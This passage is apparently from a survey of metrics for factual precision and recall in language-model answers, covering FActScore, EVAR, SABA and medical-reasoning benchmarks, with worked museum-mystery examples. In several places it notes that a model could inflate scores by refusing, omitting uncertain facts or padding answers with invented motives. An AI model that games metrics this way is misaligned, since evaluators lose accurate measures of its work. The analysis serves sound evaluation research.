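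Min and colleagues say that FActScore ignores recall, so a model may score higher by refusing often or stating fewer facts. Their example is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that doesn't explain how she was restored to the line of succession. In their tests of later models, Vicuna and Alpaca models of the same size had very similar scores, though Vicuna stated about 51 facts per biography and Alpaca about 17. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

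### What followed

FActScore is still used, for example in *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with synthetic text. There, DeepSeek-V3 splits each answer into facts, typically 5 to 25, and labels each one as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The paper notes that models that make more specific claims are subject to more checks, which suggests that vague answers are safer under this score.

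Lage and Ostermann replaced the proprietary models in the FActScore pipeline with open ones, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the facts. GPT-4's score fell to 50.1%, from 73.1% or 59.9% with the two original estimators. Over ten models, however, the new scores correlated above 0.99 with those from both original estimators. The models also ranked in the same order, except that one original estimator put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4. FActScores from different pipelines are therefore not comparable, but the ranking within one pipeline seems fairly robust.

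Other successors address speed and conflicting sources. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) note that checking claims one at a time can take more than 100 seconds per answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims in a single pass.

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, drop the assumption that the source is free of conflicts. A language model estimates how likely each retrieved passage is to entail or contradict each claim, and a program combines these estimates into a probability that the claim is true. In their example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The claim starts at even odds. If both passages are reliable, the odds become

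(0.8 × 0.1) : (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 : 0.18

which is a probability of about 0.31. The full calculation also allows a 1% chance that each passage is false, and gives 0.32. If a third passage contradicts the second, the claim's probability rises to 0.59. A program for detective stories could use the same method and trust a suspect's alibi less than a key-card record.

On the biographies with human labels, a version of this method based on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters estimated precision with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for FActScore's prompt. On 1,000 claims, each paired with one supporting and one conflicting passage, its accuracy was 88%, compared with 35% for FActScore's prompt. With a Mixtral model, FActScore's prompt reached 74%. But every claim was true, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

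Several groups have added a recall score to factual precision. The simplest, which Marinescu and colleagues also use, needs no reference list:

R_K = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

Here *S* is the number of supported claims in the answer, and *K* is the number required for full recall, such as the median number of claims per answer. Any *K* supported claims give full recall, whatever they are about.

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reference lists instead, as SABA and EVAR do. Its benchmark has 1,096 questions. For 649, four language models wrote answers, and the facts that passed a web check became the reference. For the other 447, the facts come from highly rated answers on Reddit. GPT-4o recovered 77% of the facts in the model-written references but only 17% of those in the human-written ones, while its precision was similar on both (85% and 81%). GPT-4o had written some of the references,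 which inflates the 77%, and human answers are more varied. The gap shows that recall depends strongly on who writes the list. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that recall comes out too low if the list omits relevant facts.

They also give an example of an accurate but not very useful answer. Asked why English is not the official language of the United States, even though every official document is in English, a model replied that the country has no official language at the federal level, and gave no reason. The answer had 100% precision and 34% recall.

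*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) returns to weighting content by importance, as the pyramid method did. A language model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for centrality to the topic. A program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them into a weight. Recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all the reference facts. Suppose R1 ("Marsh had been selling forged paintings") and R2 ("Holt had discovered the forgeries") each have a weight of 1, and R3 ("Marsh feared that Holt would report him") has a weight of 0.5. An answer that covers R1 and R2 but omits R3 would score 2/2.5, or 0.8, instead of the unweighted 2/3.

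### Four differences from proposition recall

| | Proposition recall in EVAR | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Propositions in the reference | Facts in the model's answer |
| Standard | The annotators' list | A knowledge source |
| Check | Similarity of two embeddings | A person or model compares the fact with the source |
| Unseen error | Unsupported additions | Omissions |

Recall divides by the number of propositions in the reference, so the denominator is the same for every system. FActScore divides by the number of facts in the answer, so a model can raise its score by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. An empty answer gets a recall of 0, while FActScore excludes it from the average.

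Recall counts only what the annotators listed, while FActScore gives credit for anything the source supports, even if it has little to do with the question.

The difference in how facts are checked is the easiest to remove, since recall can also use a language model as the judge. For each reference fact, Jafari and colleagues ask a language model whether anything in the answer states or entails that fact. This rule doesn't require one-to-one matching, so P1 ("Holt found out that Marsh was selling fakes") would count for both R1 and R2.

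### Three answers to the museum case

Suppose one model gives a short, accurate account of Marsh's motive, with two propositions:

- "Marsh sold forged paintings"
- "Holt found out about the forgeries"

Another model gives a long, speculative account with eight:

- "Marsh sold forged paintings"
- "Holt found out about the forgeries"
- "Marsh was afraid that Holt would report him"
- "Marsh had gambling debts"
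- "Marsh was in love with the conservator"
- "Holt had blocked Marsh's promotion"
- "The dealer was blackmailing Marsh"
- "Marsh expected to inherit Holt's house"

A third model doesn't answer the question and instead lists four safe details: Holt was the registrar, Marsh is the curator, Holt drank tea, and the museum has a staff kitchen.

In this example, the story supports R1 to R3 and the four safe details but none of the last five claims in the long answer, and the matcher makes no mistakes. The table also gives F1 and F1@3, a variant that replaces recall with R_K at *K* = 3.

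| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long answer | 3/8 | 3/3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Safe details | 4/4 | 0/3 | 0 | 1.00 |

Recall ranks the long answer first, although most of it is invented. Precision doesn't distinguish the short answer from the safe details, and F1@3 ranks the safe details first. F1 gives the most sensible order here, but it doesn't show why an answer lost points. This supports Liu and colleagues' decision to measure coverage and unsupported content separately.

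True but irrelevant claims also raise precision in real evaluations. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that VeriScore, a successor of FActScore that checks claims against web search results, credits supported claims even if they are irrelevant or repeated. Among methods that produce long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general instructions.

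In practice, too, long answers can raise recall but lower precision. Jafari and colleagues compared six models on questions that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the most claims per reference fact (8.1) and had the highest recall (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 and had almost the same recall (42.6%) but a precision of 38.6%. The other four models showed no clear trade-off.

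### Why an extra proposition never lowers recall

The five invented propositions in the long answer don't lower its recall, and under greedy matching no added proposition can. To show this, we can match an answer's propositions with the references, repeat the matching after the model adds one proposition, Q, and compare the two runs one candidate pair at a time. Pairs that don't include Q have the same similarities in both runs, and a fixed rule for ties keeps them in the same order.

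1. Until the run with Q accepts a pair that contains Q, both runs make the same decisions. If it never accepts one, the two recalls are equal.
2. Suppose it matches Q with a reference R. It is now one match ahead. R is taken in this run and free in the run without Q, while every other reference and every old prediction has the same status in both.
3. The run without Q can catch up only by matching R with some prediction P. Both runs have then used the same references, but P is still free in the run with Q.
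4. From then on, the runs can differ only over P. If P finds a free reference in the run with Q, that run is one match ahead again. P's new partner now plays the part of R, and the argument returns to step 3.

The run with Q therefore always has either the same number of matches as the other run or one more, and it recovers every reference that the other run recovers. If there are several additions, the argument applies to each in turn. It requires only that Q doesn't change the order of the old pairs, so it holds for both meanings of "greedy".

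Recall can rise because a model repeats itself. At a threshold of 0.8, P1 to P3 scored 1/3, because the program matched P1 with R1 and no remaining proposition was similar enough to R2. Suppose the model adds P4, "Marsh dealt in counterfeit art", which repeats P2 ("Marsh sold forged pictures"). Give P4 an invented similarity of 0.90 to R1 and less than 0.8 to the other references. The program now matches P4 with R1 first, then P1 with R2 at 0.82, and recall doubles to 2/3.

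Adding a proposition also cannot lower recall under exact matching for the largest number of pairs, since the old matching is still available. It can lower recall under Hungarian matching with a threshold applied at the end. In the earlier example, with similarities of 0.85 and 0.79 for A and 0.79 and 0.10 for B, A alone recovers one of the two references, but adding B reduces recall to 0.

The proof assumes that the propositions from the rest of the answer stay the same. In practice GPT-5.5 might split or classify a longer answer differently, so an addition could occasionally lower recall. Still, to get a high recall, a model should mention every suspicious detail about every suspect, and every motive it can generate.

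EVAR's 512-token limit restrains this strategy only slightly. An answer can fit roughly 40 statements of about eight words each, even with room set aside for the suspects' probabilities. That is about three times the average number of annotated clues in the hardest stories. The incentive would matter most if somebody trained a model to maximize the score. Recall alone also can't support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that SABA's higher scores are a sign of "more faithful reconstruction" of motive and method, because adding invented motives to an answer doesn't lower its score.

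### How EVAR counts unsupported claims

Liu and colleagues therefore report two further rates. GPT-5.5 splits each final answer into atomic claims and compares each claim with the annotated evidence. It labels the claim "Support" if the evidence entails or directly justifies it, "Contradict" if the evidence conflicts with it, and "Unknown" if the evidence doesn't settle it. The unsupported claim rate (UCR) and the contradiction rate (CR) are

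UCR = (claims labelled Unknown or Contradict) / (all claims)

CR = (claims labelled Contradict) / (all claims)

with the claims pooled over all cases. Every contradicted claim is also unsupported, so CR can't exceed UCR. The difference between them is the share of claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. 1 − UCR is a measure of factual precision much like FActScore, except that longer answers count for more because the claims are pooled.

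The table gives the results for the 100 complex stories, all with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model. The last column is UCR minus CR.

| Method | UCR (%) | CR (%) | Neither supported nor contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 31.6 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| Chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning) | 28.4 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Self-Refine (the model revises its answer) | 25.1 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
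| Graph of Thoughts (branching lines of reasoning) | 15.9 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| EVAR | 8.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

EVAR reduced both rates by about 70% compared with chain-of-thought. It also had the highest evidence recall of the five, so its answers didn't avoid unsupported claims by leaving the evidence out. Its lower rates make speculation an unlikely explanation for its lead in recall.

Part of the improvement comes from a filter in EVAR that checks its hypotheses with the same three labels and keeps only the supported ones. Without this filter, UCR rose to 17.8%. EVAR is thus designed to reduce almost exactly what UCR measures. This is legitimate, and DeepSeek did the filtering while GPT-5.5 did the scoring. In one additional test GPT-5.5 did both, and UCR was 7.1%, the lowest of the five underlying models. Claude-4.5 and Gemini-2.5 were close, at 7.4% and 7.6%, so there is little sign of bias in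 GPT-5.5's scoring of its own output.

The rate of unsupported claims can also fall without the model removing any of them. The long museum answer has five unsupported claims out of eight, or 62.5%. If the model also mentions the key-card record and the moved tea tin, the rate drops to 5/10. Recall doesn't penalize this kind of padding either, so evaluators should report the number of claims per answer next to both scores, as Min and colleagues recommend for FActScore.

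### True claims that count as unsupported

GPT-5.5 checks claims against the annotated evidence, not the full story. If a model repeats a detail from the story that no annotator listed as evidence, such as the night guard starting work at ten, GPT-5.5 labels the claim "Unknown", the same label it gives to an invented detail such as a gambling debt.

In the museum case, neither of the two annotated clues concerns the forgeries. A judge who saw only these clues would label both claims in the short answer "Unknown", giving it a UCR of 100%, even though the story supports both claims and they match R1 and R2.

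EVAR's complex stories have more annotated clues, 13.4 on average, but they are also 1,413 words long. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore data contained one atomic fact for every 4.5 words. At that rate, a complex story would contain about 300 facts. Fiction is probably less dense than a biography, and many details don't matter, but the annotated clues cover only a small part of what a model could truthfully repeat.

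Studies of factual precision show how much a narrow source can lower scores. Jafari and colleagues used the same 183 people as Min and colleagues but checked claims only against the passages they had retrieved. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3% precision, far below the 58.3% that the older ChatGPT scored in 2023. The newer model was probably not that much worse, and the most common label in Jafari and colleagues' results was "not supported" rather than "contradicted".

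*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* makes a more direct comparison by checking the same biography claims against two sources. When the source was the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that write long answers, and their ranking changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results supported. In a comparison with human annotators, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it marked as supported but only 65% of those it marked as unsupported.

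Some of the 28.4% of claims in the chain-of-thought answers were probably true details of the story, so the figure is not the share of claims that were made up. The contradiction rate is less prone to this error because it counts only claims that conflict with an annotated clue, but it misses conflicts with the rest of the text. The same problem may also distort the comparison between methods, since a method that cites many minor details will look worse than one that keeps to the main clues.

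FActScore's estimator has to retrieve passages because Wikipedia is too large to fit in a prompt. A story of 1,413 words does fit, so GPT-5.5 could check each claim against the full text.

### Whether to split the answer or the reference

A language model acting as a judge can measure precision by splitting the answer into claims and looking for each one in the reference, which reveals unsupported claims. To measure recall, it can split the reference instead and look for each part in the answer, which reveals omissions. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares these two designs with a judge that splits both texts and a holistic judge that splits neither. Each judge labels answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference.

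One of the three datasets, ASQA, has ambiguous questions with several correct answers. Zhang made two responses to each of 200 ASQA questions. The response labelled "supported" was an exact copy of the reference, and the one labelled "partially supported" contained only half of the listed answers. The table gives the share of these 400 responses that each judge labelled correctly.

| Judge | Splits the answer | Splits neither | Splits both | Splits the reference |
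|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | 0.7775 | 0.8500 | 0.9000 | 0.9750 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5650 | 0.7200 | 0.8025 | 0.9325 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.5500 | 0.6975 | 0.7550 | 0.8675 |

Splitting the reference was clearly best, but these labels reward completeness by design. An answer with half of the content can still be entirely correct, so a judge checking its claims finds nothing wrong. When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers, and Gemini Flash Lite only 12.5%. These two did little better than a judge that called every answer "supported", which would have scored 0.5. Zhang treats the result as evidence that splitting the reference enforces strict completeness, not that it judges facts better.

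On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as the holistic method for every judge. The wrong answers in this dataset are common misconceptions, which are the kind of false claim that splitting is meant to detect.

Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all from ASQA, each time accepting an answer that was correct but incomplete. One such answer gave the date the 13th Amendment was ratified, while the reference also covered its passage by Congress. The hand-made labels changed the ranking of the methods. Splitting the answer got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, the holistic method 52 or 53, and splitting the reference 50 to 52. The methods differed by only a few answers, and Zhang was the only labeller and may have seen the judges' outputs first. The results show that the best design depends on what the label means, but not which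 design people in general would prefer.

The short museum answer is a similar case. It omits Marsh's fear, so a judge that splits the reference into propositions should call the answer partially supported, while a judge that splits the answer should call it supported.

Another test used answers that models had written themselves, as in a detective benchmark. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete. Nobody had checked whether these answers were complete, so some of the rejections were surely correct. Still, a model that has never seen the reference will rarely cover everything in it, and a strict standard of completeness may reject many answers that a reader would find satisfactory.

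On ASQA, splitting both texts was less accurate than splitting the reference alone, and it used about a third more tokens. The judge had to combine two kinds of finding, omissions and unsupported claims, into one label. Benchmarks such as EVAR avoid this by reporting recall and unsupported claims separately.

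## What published results and human checks show

SABA and EVAR have higher recall than almost every system they are compared with in their papers. How reliable these leads are depends on the number of cases tested and on whether the scorer's matches agree with a person's. Neither paper checks its matches against human judgments, but doctors have checked the matches in some medical benchmarks that compute a similar recall.

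### SABA's recall on 31 cases

Fan and colleagues compared nine systems on 5 easy, 15 medium and 11 complex cases. The table gives the percentage recall of five of the systems, with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model. Each cell lists recall on easy, medium and complex cases, in that order.

| System | Motive | Method | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.0 / 64.3 / 59.4 | 60.5 / 58.0 / 58.9 | 71.0 / 62.5 / 58.7 |
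| Chain-of-thought | 77.5 / 64.9 / 61.0 | 65.1 / 62.0 / 59.7 | 75.9 / 72.2 / 61.9 |
| Self-Refine | 66.9 / 66.7 / 62.0 | 68.5 / 65.0 / 61.4 | 80.3 / 76.4 / 65.5 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 78.6 / 79.9 / 69.8 | 82.2 / 72.1 / 66.9 | 90.5 / 87.9 / 77.3 |
| SABA | 84.3 / 74.9 / 73.4 | 85.8 / 73.5 / 72.7 | 93.8 / 92.2 / 83.3 |

SABA has the highest recall of the nine systems in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is motives in medium cases, where Graph of Thoughts scores 79.9 and SABA scores 74.9. Medium cases are the largest of the three groups, and SABA's 5-point deficit there is bigger than its 3.6-point lead on motives in complex cases.

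With Gemini-1.5-Flash as the underlying model, SABA led in all nine comparisons. On motives in the medium cases, it scored 68.8 and Graph of Thoughts scored 56.4. Changing the model shifted the gap on these same 15 stories by more than 17 points. The two systems may suit different models, but the gap is also likely to be unstable with so few stories.

### EVAR's recall on 300 cases

Liu and colleagues used a much larger set, with 100 stories at each difficulty level, and ran DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model. In this table, "Clues" is their evidence coverage score.

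| System | Motive | Method | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.8 / 63.6 / 60.0 | 60.7 / 58.6 / 58.2 | 70.8 / 61.9 / 59.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 77.9 / 65.7 / 60.3 | 64.6 / 62.3 / 60.4 | 76.2 / 71.6 / 61.6 |
| Self-Refine | 66.5 / 66.9 / 62.7 | 68.8 / 64.8 / 60.6 | 79.7 / 76.5 / 66.1 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 78.9 / 79.6 / 70.1 | 81.8 / 72.9 / 66.7 | 90.8 / 87.6 / 77.6 |
| EVAR | 82.7 / 80.8 / 72.6 | 85.6 / 77.6 / 72.2 | 93.5 / 90.6 / 83.3 |

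EVAR has the highest recall in all nine comparisons. On complex stories, its lead is clearest for the clues, where it scores 83.3 against 77.6 for Graph of Thoughts. For the motive, it leads by only 2.5 points on complex stories and 1.2 on medium ones.

Two further tests support the result for clues. Without the filter that admits only supported hypotheses, EVAR's evidence coverage on complex stories fell from 83.3 to 74.4. Without the rule that gives harder stories more rounds of refinement, it fell to 64.7, not far above chain-of-thought. Liu and colleagues also ran EVAR and Graph of Thoughts on four other models, and EVAR led by 5.2 to 6.5 points on each, so its lead probably doesn't depend on one particular model. But the same scorer produced every number, so the tests can't detect an error in the scorer, such as a tendency to match EVAR's wording more easily.

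### What the reported deviations leave out

Both papers print a standard deviation next to each recall. For evidence coverage on complex stories it is 0.23 for EVAR and 0.31 for Graph of Thoughts, both very small compared with a lead of 5.7 points. These deviations come from three runs on the same stories. Fan and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which means the model picks the most probable next word each time, so repeated runs should be nearly identical. Liu and colleagues do the same except for systems that need random sampling. We can therefore learn little from a small deviation about how the scores would change with different stories.

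Resampling the cases gives a better idea of that uncertainty. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) did this for a similar recall score on medical cases in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*. They used a *bootstrap*, which meant drawing a new set of cases from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the mean 100,000 times. GPT-5-medium recovered 68.2% of the reference facts on 98 neurology cases (95% interval 64.7% to 71.6%) and 48.2% on 23 internal medicine cases (41.0% to 55.5%).

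If detective stories vary about as much, a recall measured on 100 stories is uncertain by roughly 3.5 points in either direction, and one measured on 11 stories by roughly 10. The uncertainty in the difference between two systems is usually smaller, because a hard story lowers both scores. Suppose the difference in recall between two systems has a standard deviation of 20 points from story to story (an invented figure). The standard error of the average difference is then

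20/√100 = 2.0 points for 100 stories

20/√11 ≈ 6.0 points for 11 stories

EVAR's lead on the clues of complex stories would be almost three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its lead on motives would be 1.25 standard errors, and SABA's lead on the motives of 11 complex cases only 0.6. Because each case counts equally in the average, a single story in which SABA recovered two more of five motive statements would account for SABA's whole lead.

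The small number of cases also makes another of Fan and colleagues' figures hard to interpret. SABA's "suspect accuracy" on the five easy cases is 85.7%, with a deviation of 0.7. If this were the share of cases in which SABA named the right culprit, each run would score a multiple of 20%, so the mean of three runs could be 80% or 86.7% but nothing in between. The paper describes the measure only as perpetrator identification. It may give partial credit, in which case it isn't accuracy in the usual sense.

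### Two tables that nearly coincide

The two papers use the same eight existing systems as baselines, though Liu and colleagues say they ran one of them in a prompt-only version. Both papers score each baseline on three kinds of recall at three levels of difficulty, which gives 72 scores to compare between them. All 72 agree to within 0.9 points, and the average difference is about 0.5.

The second experiment used 300 stories instead of 31, and its complex stories averaged 1,413 words instead of 950. It also used a different underlying model, encoder and threshold. The two experiments' scores for naming the culprit are also within 0.8 points of each other for every baseline, although EVAR's score is the average probability that a system gives to the culprit, with half credit for accomplices. Neither paper explains the agreement.

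Readers therefore can't use the tables to separate the threshold's effect from that of the other changes between the two papers. If the answers, propositions and encoder stay the same, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 can only lower recall under EVAR's matching rule or leave it unchanged. Neither paper reports scores for one set of answers at several thresholds, which would test the effect directly.

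Liu and colleagues did run such a test on a different setting, the maximum number of refinement rounds. Evidence coverage on complex stories rose by 9.6 points when they raised the maximum from 0 to 1, but by only 0.6 points when they raised it from 3 to 4. Testing the matching threshold this way would take much less computation, because the model wouldn't have to answer again and the program could reuse the propositions and their embeddings.

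Liu and colleagues themselves ask readers to treat their scores as "fixed-judge automatic diagnostics", not as results that people have verified.

### Medical cases with a language model as the matcher

A published medical case report describes a patient at length, with scattered clues and several plausible diagnoses, and then an expert explains which diagnosis is right and why the others are wrong. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned such reports into a benchmark. They started from 98,994 reports and kept those that discuss alternative diagnoses. Language models rewrote them as questions and filtered out poor ones, which left 14,489 cases, 897 of them in the test set.

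For each case *i*, let *R*ᵢ be the set of reasons in the doctors' report and *T*ᵢ the set of reasons in the model's written reasoning. The recall for the case and the average over *N* cases are

cᵢ = |*R*ᵢ ∩ *T*ᵢ| / |*R*ᵢ|

Reasoning recall = (1/*N*) Σ cᵢ

This is proposition recall with per-case averaging, except that a language model, o4-mini, reads the whole reasoning and decides whether each reference reason appears in it. Nobody has to split the reasoning or choose a threshold, and one sentence can cover several reasons. Wu and colleagues chose recall over precision because a case report may not list every good reason.

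One example is a liver transplant patient with psychosis. The case report rules out three causes: a return of the original liver disease, the drug tacrolimus, and substance use or another illness. A small Llama model rules out only the first, for a recall of 1/3, and gives the wrong diagnosis. After training on other cases from the benchmark, it gives the right diagnosis, schizophrenia, and its recall rises to 3/3.

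The example also shows how lenient the matching can be. The report rules out tacrolimus because its concentration hadn't risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the concentration fell. The trained model's output includes only the drug's low levels as evidence against tacrolimus, but still gets full credit for that reason.

The table gives results for some of the models. Accuracy here means that at least one of ten attempts had the right diagnosis.

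| Model | Reasoning recall (%) | Accuracy in ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2 | 48.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 33.2 |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7 | 38.2 |
| MedReason-8B, trained on the benchmark | 52.2 | 50.1 |

These models are old, and the recall figures somewhat overstate how they do on a typical attempt. If any of a model's ten attempts was correct, Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning from a correct one, so DeepSeek-R1's typical recall would be lower than 64.2%. The models also rank differently on recall and accuracy. MedReason-8B, a Llama model trained on synthetic medical reasoning, is more accurate than the original Llama model but recovers fewer of the doctors' reasons.

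Across the models, recall correlated with accuracy (*r* = 0.71) and slightly more strongly with the length of the reasoning (*r* = 0.79), but with at most nine models, the difference between these correlations means little. A correlation with length is expected because recall never penalizes additions, so a lead in recall is easier to interpret if the answers are of similar length.

### How doctors checked the scores

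Wu and colleagues checked both the reference lists and o4-mini's matching decisions. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged the reference reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them. To check the matching, one physician looked at 89 reference reasons from 33 cases, each with a model's reasoning, and agreed with o4-mini on 84 of them, or 94% (confidence interval 84.8% to 100%).

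This is good evidence that a language model can do the matching, but it has gaps. The physician was verifying o4-mini's decisions, which makes agreement more likely than if the physician had judged the reasons independently. Only one physician did the check, so it can't show how often two would agree. The paper also doesn't say whether the five errors were false matches or missed ones. Recall on this sample would be 5.6 points too high if all five were false matches, or 5.6 points too low if all five were missed. In a mixture, the errors would partly cancel out.

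Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, computed the same kind of score and called it *completeness*. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases, all from reports published after July 2024, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. GPT-4o splits the doctors' reasoning into *M* steps and then looks for each step in the model's reasoning. With *f*ᵢ = 1 if it finds step *i* and 0 if not,

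Completeness = (1/*M*) Σ *f*ᵢ

Qiu and colleagues also report *efficiency*, the share of the model's steps that add something new, and *factuality*, the share of those useful steps that agree with medical sources found on the web. When the models had all the test results, Gemini-2.0-Flash Thinking had a completeness of 83.3% and a factuality of 98.2%. Qwen-QwQ's completeness was 80.0%, so recall alone would barely separate the two models, but its factuality was 84.0% and its efficiency only 71.2%. Qiu and colleagues attribute Qwen-QwQ's high completeness to its long-winded style.

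Four evaluators checked 100 sampled cases for each of GPT-4o's three kinds of judgment. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time on whether a step added something, 99% on factuality, and 90% on completeness, which is the judgment behind recall. The 10% error rate on completeness comes from only 100 checks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The two models differ by only 3.3 points in completeness, so errors that affect one model more than the other could reverse their order.

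A short calculation shows how. Let *t* be the true recall, *a* the share of stated references that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of missing references that it accepts by mistake. The measured recall is

*m* = *at* + *b*(1 − *t*)

Suppose two systems both have a true recall of 0.70 and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of missing references for both. It recognizes 95% of the points that the first system makes but only 85% of those that the second makes, perhaps because the second uses less familiar wording. All these values are invented. The measured recalls are

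0.95 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.695

0.85 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.625

The first system leads by 7 points even though the two are equally good. If *a* and *b* are the same for every system, the judge's errors shrink the differences between systems but don't change their order. You can't tell these two cases apart from an overall accuracy of 90% or 94%, so a human check should report errors separately for each system.

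These checks also provide little evidence about SABA and EVAR, because they concern language models that read the complete reasoning, whereas SABA and EVAR compare single propositions by cosine similarity. The medical results support changing the matcher, but they don't validate the one EVAR uses.

### Recall next to two other scores

Yang and colleagues published their benchmark, ClinMM-Bench, in July 2026. It has 1,089 cases with 3,760 medical images, and a model gets the information about each case in stages, over five or six rounds on average. A program splits both the model's reasoning and the reference reasoning into atomic facts and computes three scores:

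- *fact recall* is the share of reference facts that the model identified
- *hallucination* is the share of the model's facts that the reference doesn't support
- *fact density* is the share of the model's facts that are valid

Of the 15 models, a different one did best on each score. GPT-5-medium had the highest fact recall (59.9%), Gemini 3 Pro the lowest hallucination score (8.5%), and Llama-4-Scout the highest fact density (43.1%). Llama-4-Scout reached its density partly by leaving things out. In radiology, by far the largest specialty, its recall was 41.6%, against 59.4% for GPT-5-medium.

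For Gemini 3 Pro, the hallucination score and the density (41.2%) add up to about 50%, so roughly half of its facts were neither hallucinated nor valid. Many of these are probably true details that the reference reasoning doesn't use. Scoring these facts separately from hallucinations is more informative than EVAR's approach, which counts a true detail as unsupported if it is missing from the annotations.

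In this study, recall of facts was 2.5 to 6 percentage points lower for the versions of Qwen3-VL built for extended reasoning than for the ordinary versions of the same size, and the reasoning versions hallucinated slightly more. So the link between length and recall that Wu and colleagues found doesn't hold everywhere.

In Yang and colleagues' study, medical experts read a random sample of the cases to check that they were authentic, that the reference reasoning was complete, and that the text didn't give the diagnosis away. The methods section describes no similar review of the program that matches the facts. Two language models scored the diagnoses independently, and a program averaged their scores. Averaging reduces the influence of one judge's preferences but doesn't correct errors that both judges make.

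### Do doctors prefer the reasoning with higher recall?

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared recall with doctors' opinions for two systems, GPT-5.0 and MedGuideX, a model with 9 billion parameters. MedGuideX's developers turned medical guidelines into small programs, used these to generate questions with known answers, and trained the model on those questions. On the MedCaseReasoning test cases, MedGuideX had a reasoning recall of 62.77%, against 50.78% for GPT-5.0. However, GPT-5.0 diagnosed more of the cases correctly, 54.96% against 41.36%.

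For the human comparison, Shen and colleagues picked 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so that the physicians would compare only the reasoning. Two practising physicians each judged 20 cases, ten of which they both judged. They saw the two models' explanations in random order, without the models' names, and picked the better one or declared a tie on each of four criteria.

| Criterion | MedGuideX better | GPT-5.0 better | Tie |
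|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear reasoning | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The physicians clearly found MedGuideX's reasoning more complete, which is the property that recall should measure. This is the most direct support for recall in any of these studies, because the physicians judged the explanations themselves instead of checking a program's decisions. The faithfulness result is weaker than the reported 85% win rate suggests, because that figure leaves out ties. MedGuideX won 17 of the 40 judgments, and the physicians saw no difference in 20.

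The comparison still involves only two models, so it can't show that recall would rank nine systems as doctors would. Shen and colleagues also don't report whether MedGuideX had the higher recall in the cases where the physicians preferred it. The ten shared cases were meant to measure agreement between the physicians, but the paper doesn't report it. The totals also count these ten cases twice.

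Length is another possible explanation. In one printed example, about a woman with sudden vision loss in one eye, GPT-5.0 explains its diagnosis in three sentences and MedGuideX in eight. If that is typical, MedGuideX had more room to mention the reference reasons, and the physicians may have found its explanations more complete for the same reason. Their judgment could still be right, since a complete explanation usually takes more words. But GPT-5.0 may have considered reasons that it didn't write down. Wu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 no recall score because its full reasoning wasn't available, and GPT-5.0's score should likewise be read as a measure only of its written explanation.

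MedGuideX's 62.77% also can't be compared with DeepSeek-R1's 64.2%, although both come from the same 897 cases. Shen and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which also accepted reasons that the model covered only implicitly. They scored a single attempt per case, while Wu and colleagues chose a correct attempt from ten when there was one.

### What a proper validation needs

SABA and EVAR first need human labels for their matches. People would decide whether an answer states a given reference proposition, without seeing the program's decision. The sample should include answers from every system, since the errors may differ between systems.

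People should also label individual pairs of propositions, because an answer's total can be right even when the pairs are wrong. In the museum case at a threshold of 0.5, the program matched Holt's discovery of the forgeries (R2) with the wrong statement, and a person who checked only whether the answer mentioned the discovery wouldn't notice the mismatch.

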